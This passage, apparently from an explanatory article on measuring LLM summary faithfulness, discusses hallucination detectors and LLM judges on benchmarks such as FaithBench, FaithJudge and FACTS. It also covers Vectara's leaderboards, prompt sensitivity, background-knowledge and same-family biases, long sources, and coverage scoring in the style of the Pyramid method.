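An LLM judge has the best result in every column, but all five detectors do much worse on FaithBench than on AggreFact. Some of that drop follows from how FaithBench chose its articles. Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on 18% of summaries, and one of them will be wrong each time. On a test made entirely of such disagreements, each detector would be right only half the time.

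FaithBench is a milder case, because it selects whole articles and includes all ten summaries of each. HHEM and GPT-4o were among the detectors used for the selection, which puts them at a disadvantage. But AlignScore and MiniCheck were not, and they did badly too, so many of the summaries must be inherently hard to judge. FaithBench is useful for finding a detector's weaknesses, but its scores don't measure how often the detector is wrong on ordinary summaries.

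A judge does much better if it can see how people labeled similar cases. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that annotators marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84%, while GPT-4o reached 79.5%. The labeled examples show where summarizers tend to go wrong in that article, so the method works only for articles that people have already annotated. It still suits a leaderboard, which can test each new model on the same articles.

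GPT-4o and o3-mini are far behind the LLMs of late 2026, and a newer judge would probably beat these figures. Even when Atasoy and colleagues used only slightly newer models as judges, their reviewers often agreed with the judge over the original human label.

### What a hallucination rate depends on

Vectara's leaderboard measures hallucination rates with the company's own detector, HHEM. The current leaderboard, updated in May 2026, uses HHEM-2.3 on articles of 50 to 24,000 words. Outsiders can download an earlier version of the detector, but Vectara doesn't release the articles. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the test but also prevents anyone else from checking the verdicts. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI systems to companies that worry about hallucination.

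Vectara runs a second leaderboard, based on FaithJudge, that also covers question answering and descriptions of data. Among the models listed in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. These rates can't be compared with those on the first leaderboard, because the detector, articles and tasks all differ.

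The choice of articles alone can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. On FaithBench's difficult articles, most annotators found contradicted or unsupported content in 396 of the 750 summaries (53%).

A detector's mistakes also distort the measured rate of unfaithful summaries, especially when real errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If 2% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, its measured rate will be 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%. A model with twice as many unfaithful summaries will have a measured rate of 8%, which is only about 23% higher, because most of the flagged summaries in both cases are false alarms.

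Some published scores also combine summarization with other abilities. Google DeepMind's (2025) FACTS score averages accuracy over four benchmarks, one of which tests how well a model answers factual questions without a source, so a model could be faithful to every document and still get a mediocre average.

### Faults that remain

The wording of the prompt can affect an LLM judge's score as much as the choice of model. Tang and colleagues later added ChatGPT to their comparison. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, it scored 66% when asked for a direct answer and 50%, no better than guessing, when asked to reason step by step. Prompts affect larger models too. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on meeting summaries, Qwen2.5-72B scored 69% with one prompt and 83% with another. GPT-4o's results varied less, at 76% and 82%. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a judge can give different verdicts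 on the same text from one run to the next.

**Background knowledge.** An LLM judge may use its background knowledge to accept a true statement that the source doesn't support. FaithBench labels such additions "benign". FaithJudge, using o3-mini, labeled 50 of the 84 benign summaries consistent with the source. When "benign" was available as a separate label, it chose that label for only 10 of them. Readers who welcome correct additions may not mind, but by the strict definition the judge missed most of these hallucinations.

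**Bias toward similar models.** A judge may be more lenient with text from models in its own family because it shares their habits and mistakes. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a benchmark of how closely LLMs stick to a given document, combines judges from three companies: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Combining judges limits the influence of any one model, but not of a bias they all share. It also doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of four judges scored 80%, while o3-mini alone scored 84%.

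**Long sources.** In *TRUE*, the three best measures all became less accurate once the source was longer than about 200 words, though the whole-text entailment model and Q² still had an AUC above 82.5% on sources of more than 500 words. A whole report or court judgment is far longer than that. The evidence for one claim may also be spread over many pages, a case *MiniCheck*'s benchmark does not test. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one remedy, INFUSE, which gathers source sentences one at a time until it has the context needed to check a summary sentence. For Candidate A, that would mean collecting all three sentences of the bridge story, even if they were far apart.

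A measure that averages over a summary can still give a high score when the summary contains a small error. In an example from *TRUE*, the source said French police had questioned a politician and his wife over claims that she had been paid for fake work, but the summary said the claims were that she had "worked illegally". Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions it used had the same answer in both texts.

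### Checking coverage with a judge

LLM judges can measure coverage by reversing the comparison and looking for a list of key facts in the summary. Zhou and colleagues' completeness score for conversation summaries works this way.

This is the Pyramid method with an LLM in place of the annotators. On the bridge summaries, a perfect judge would reproduce the coverage counts made by hand at the start. But the list of facts usually lacks the Pyramid's weights, because those require several references. If there is no reference and the LLM writes the list from the source, the score depends on which facts the LLM selects as important.

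A judge can also distinguish Candidate B's wrong date from a missing one, which the modified Pyramid score does not. If the judge chooses between "conveyed", "missing" and "contradicted", it would mark the June date as contradicted when the summary gives the wrong date and as missing when it gives none. The coverage score would be the same in both cases.
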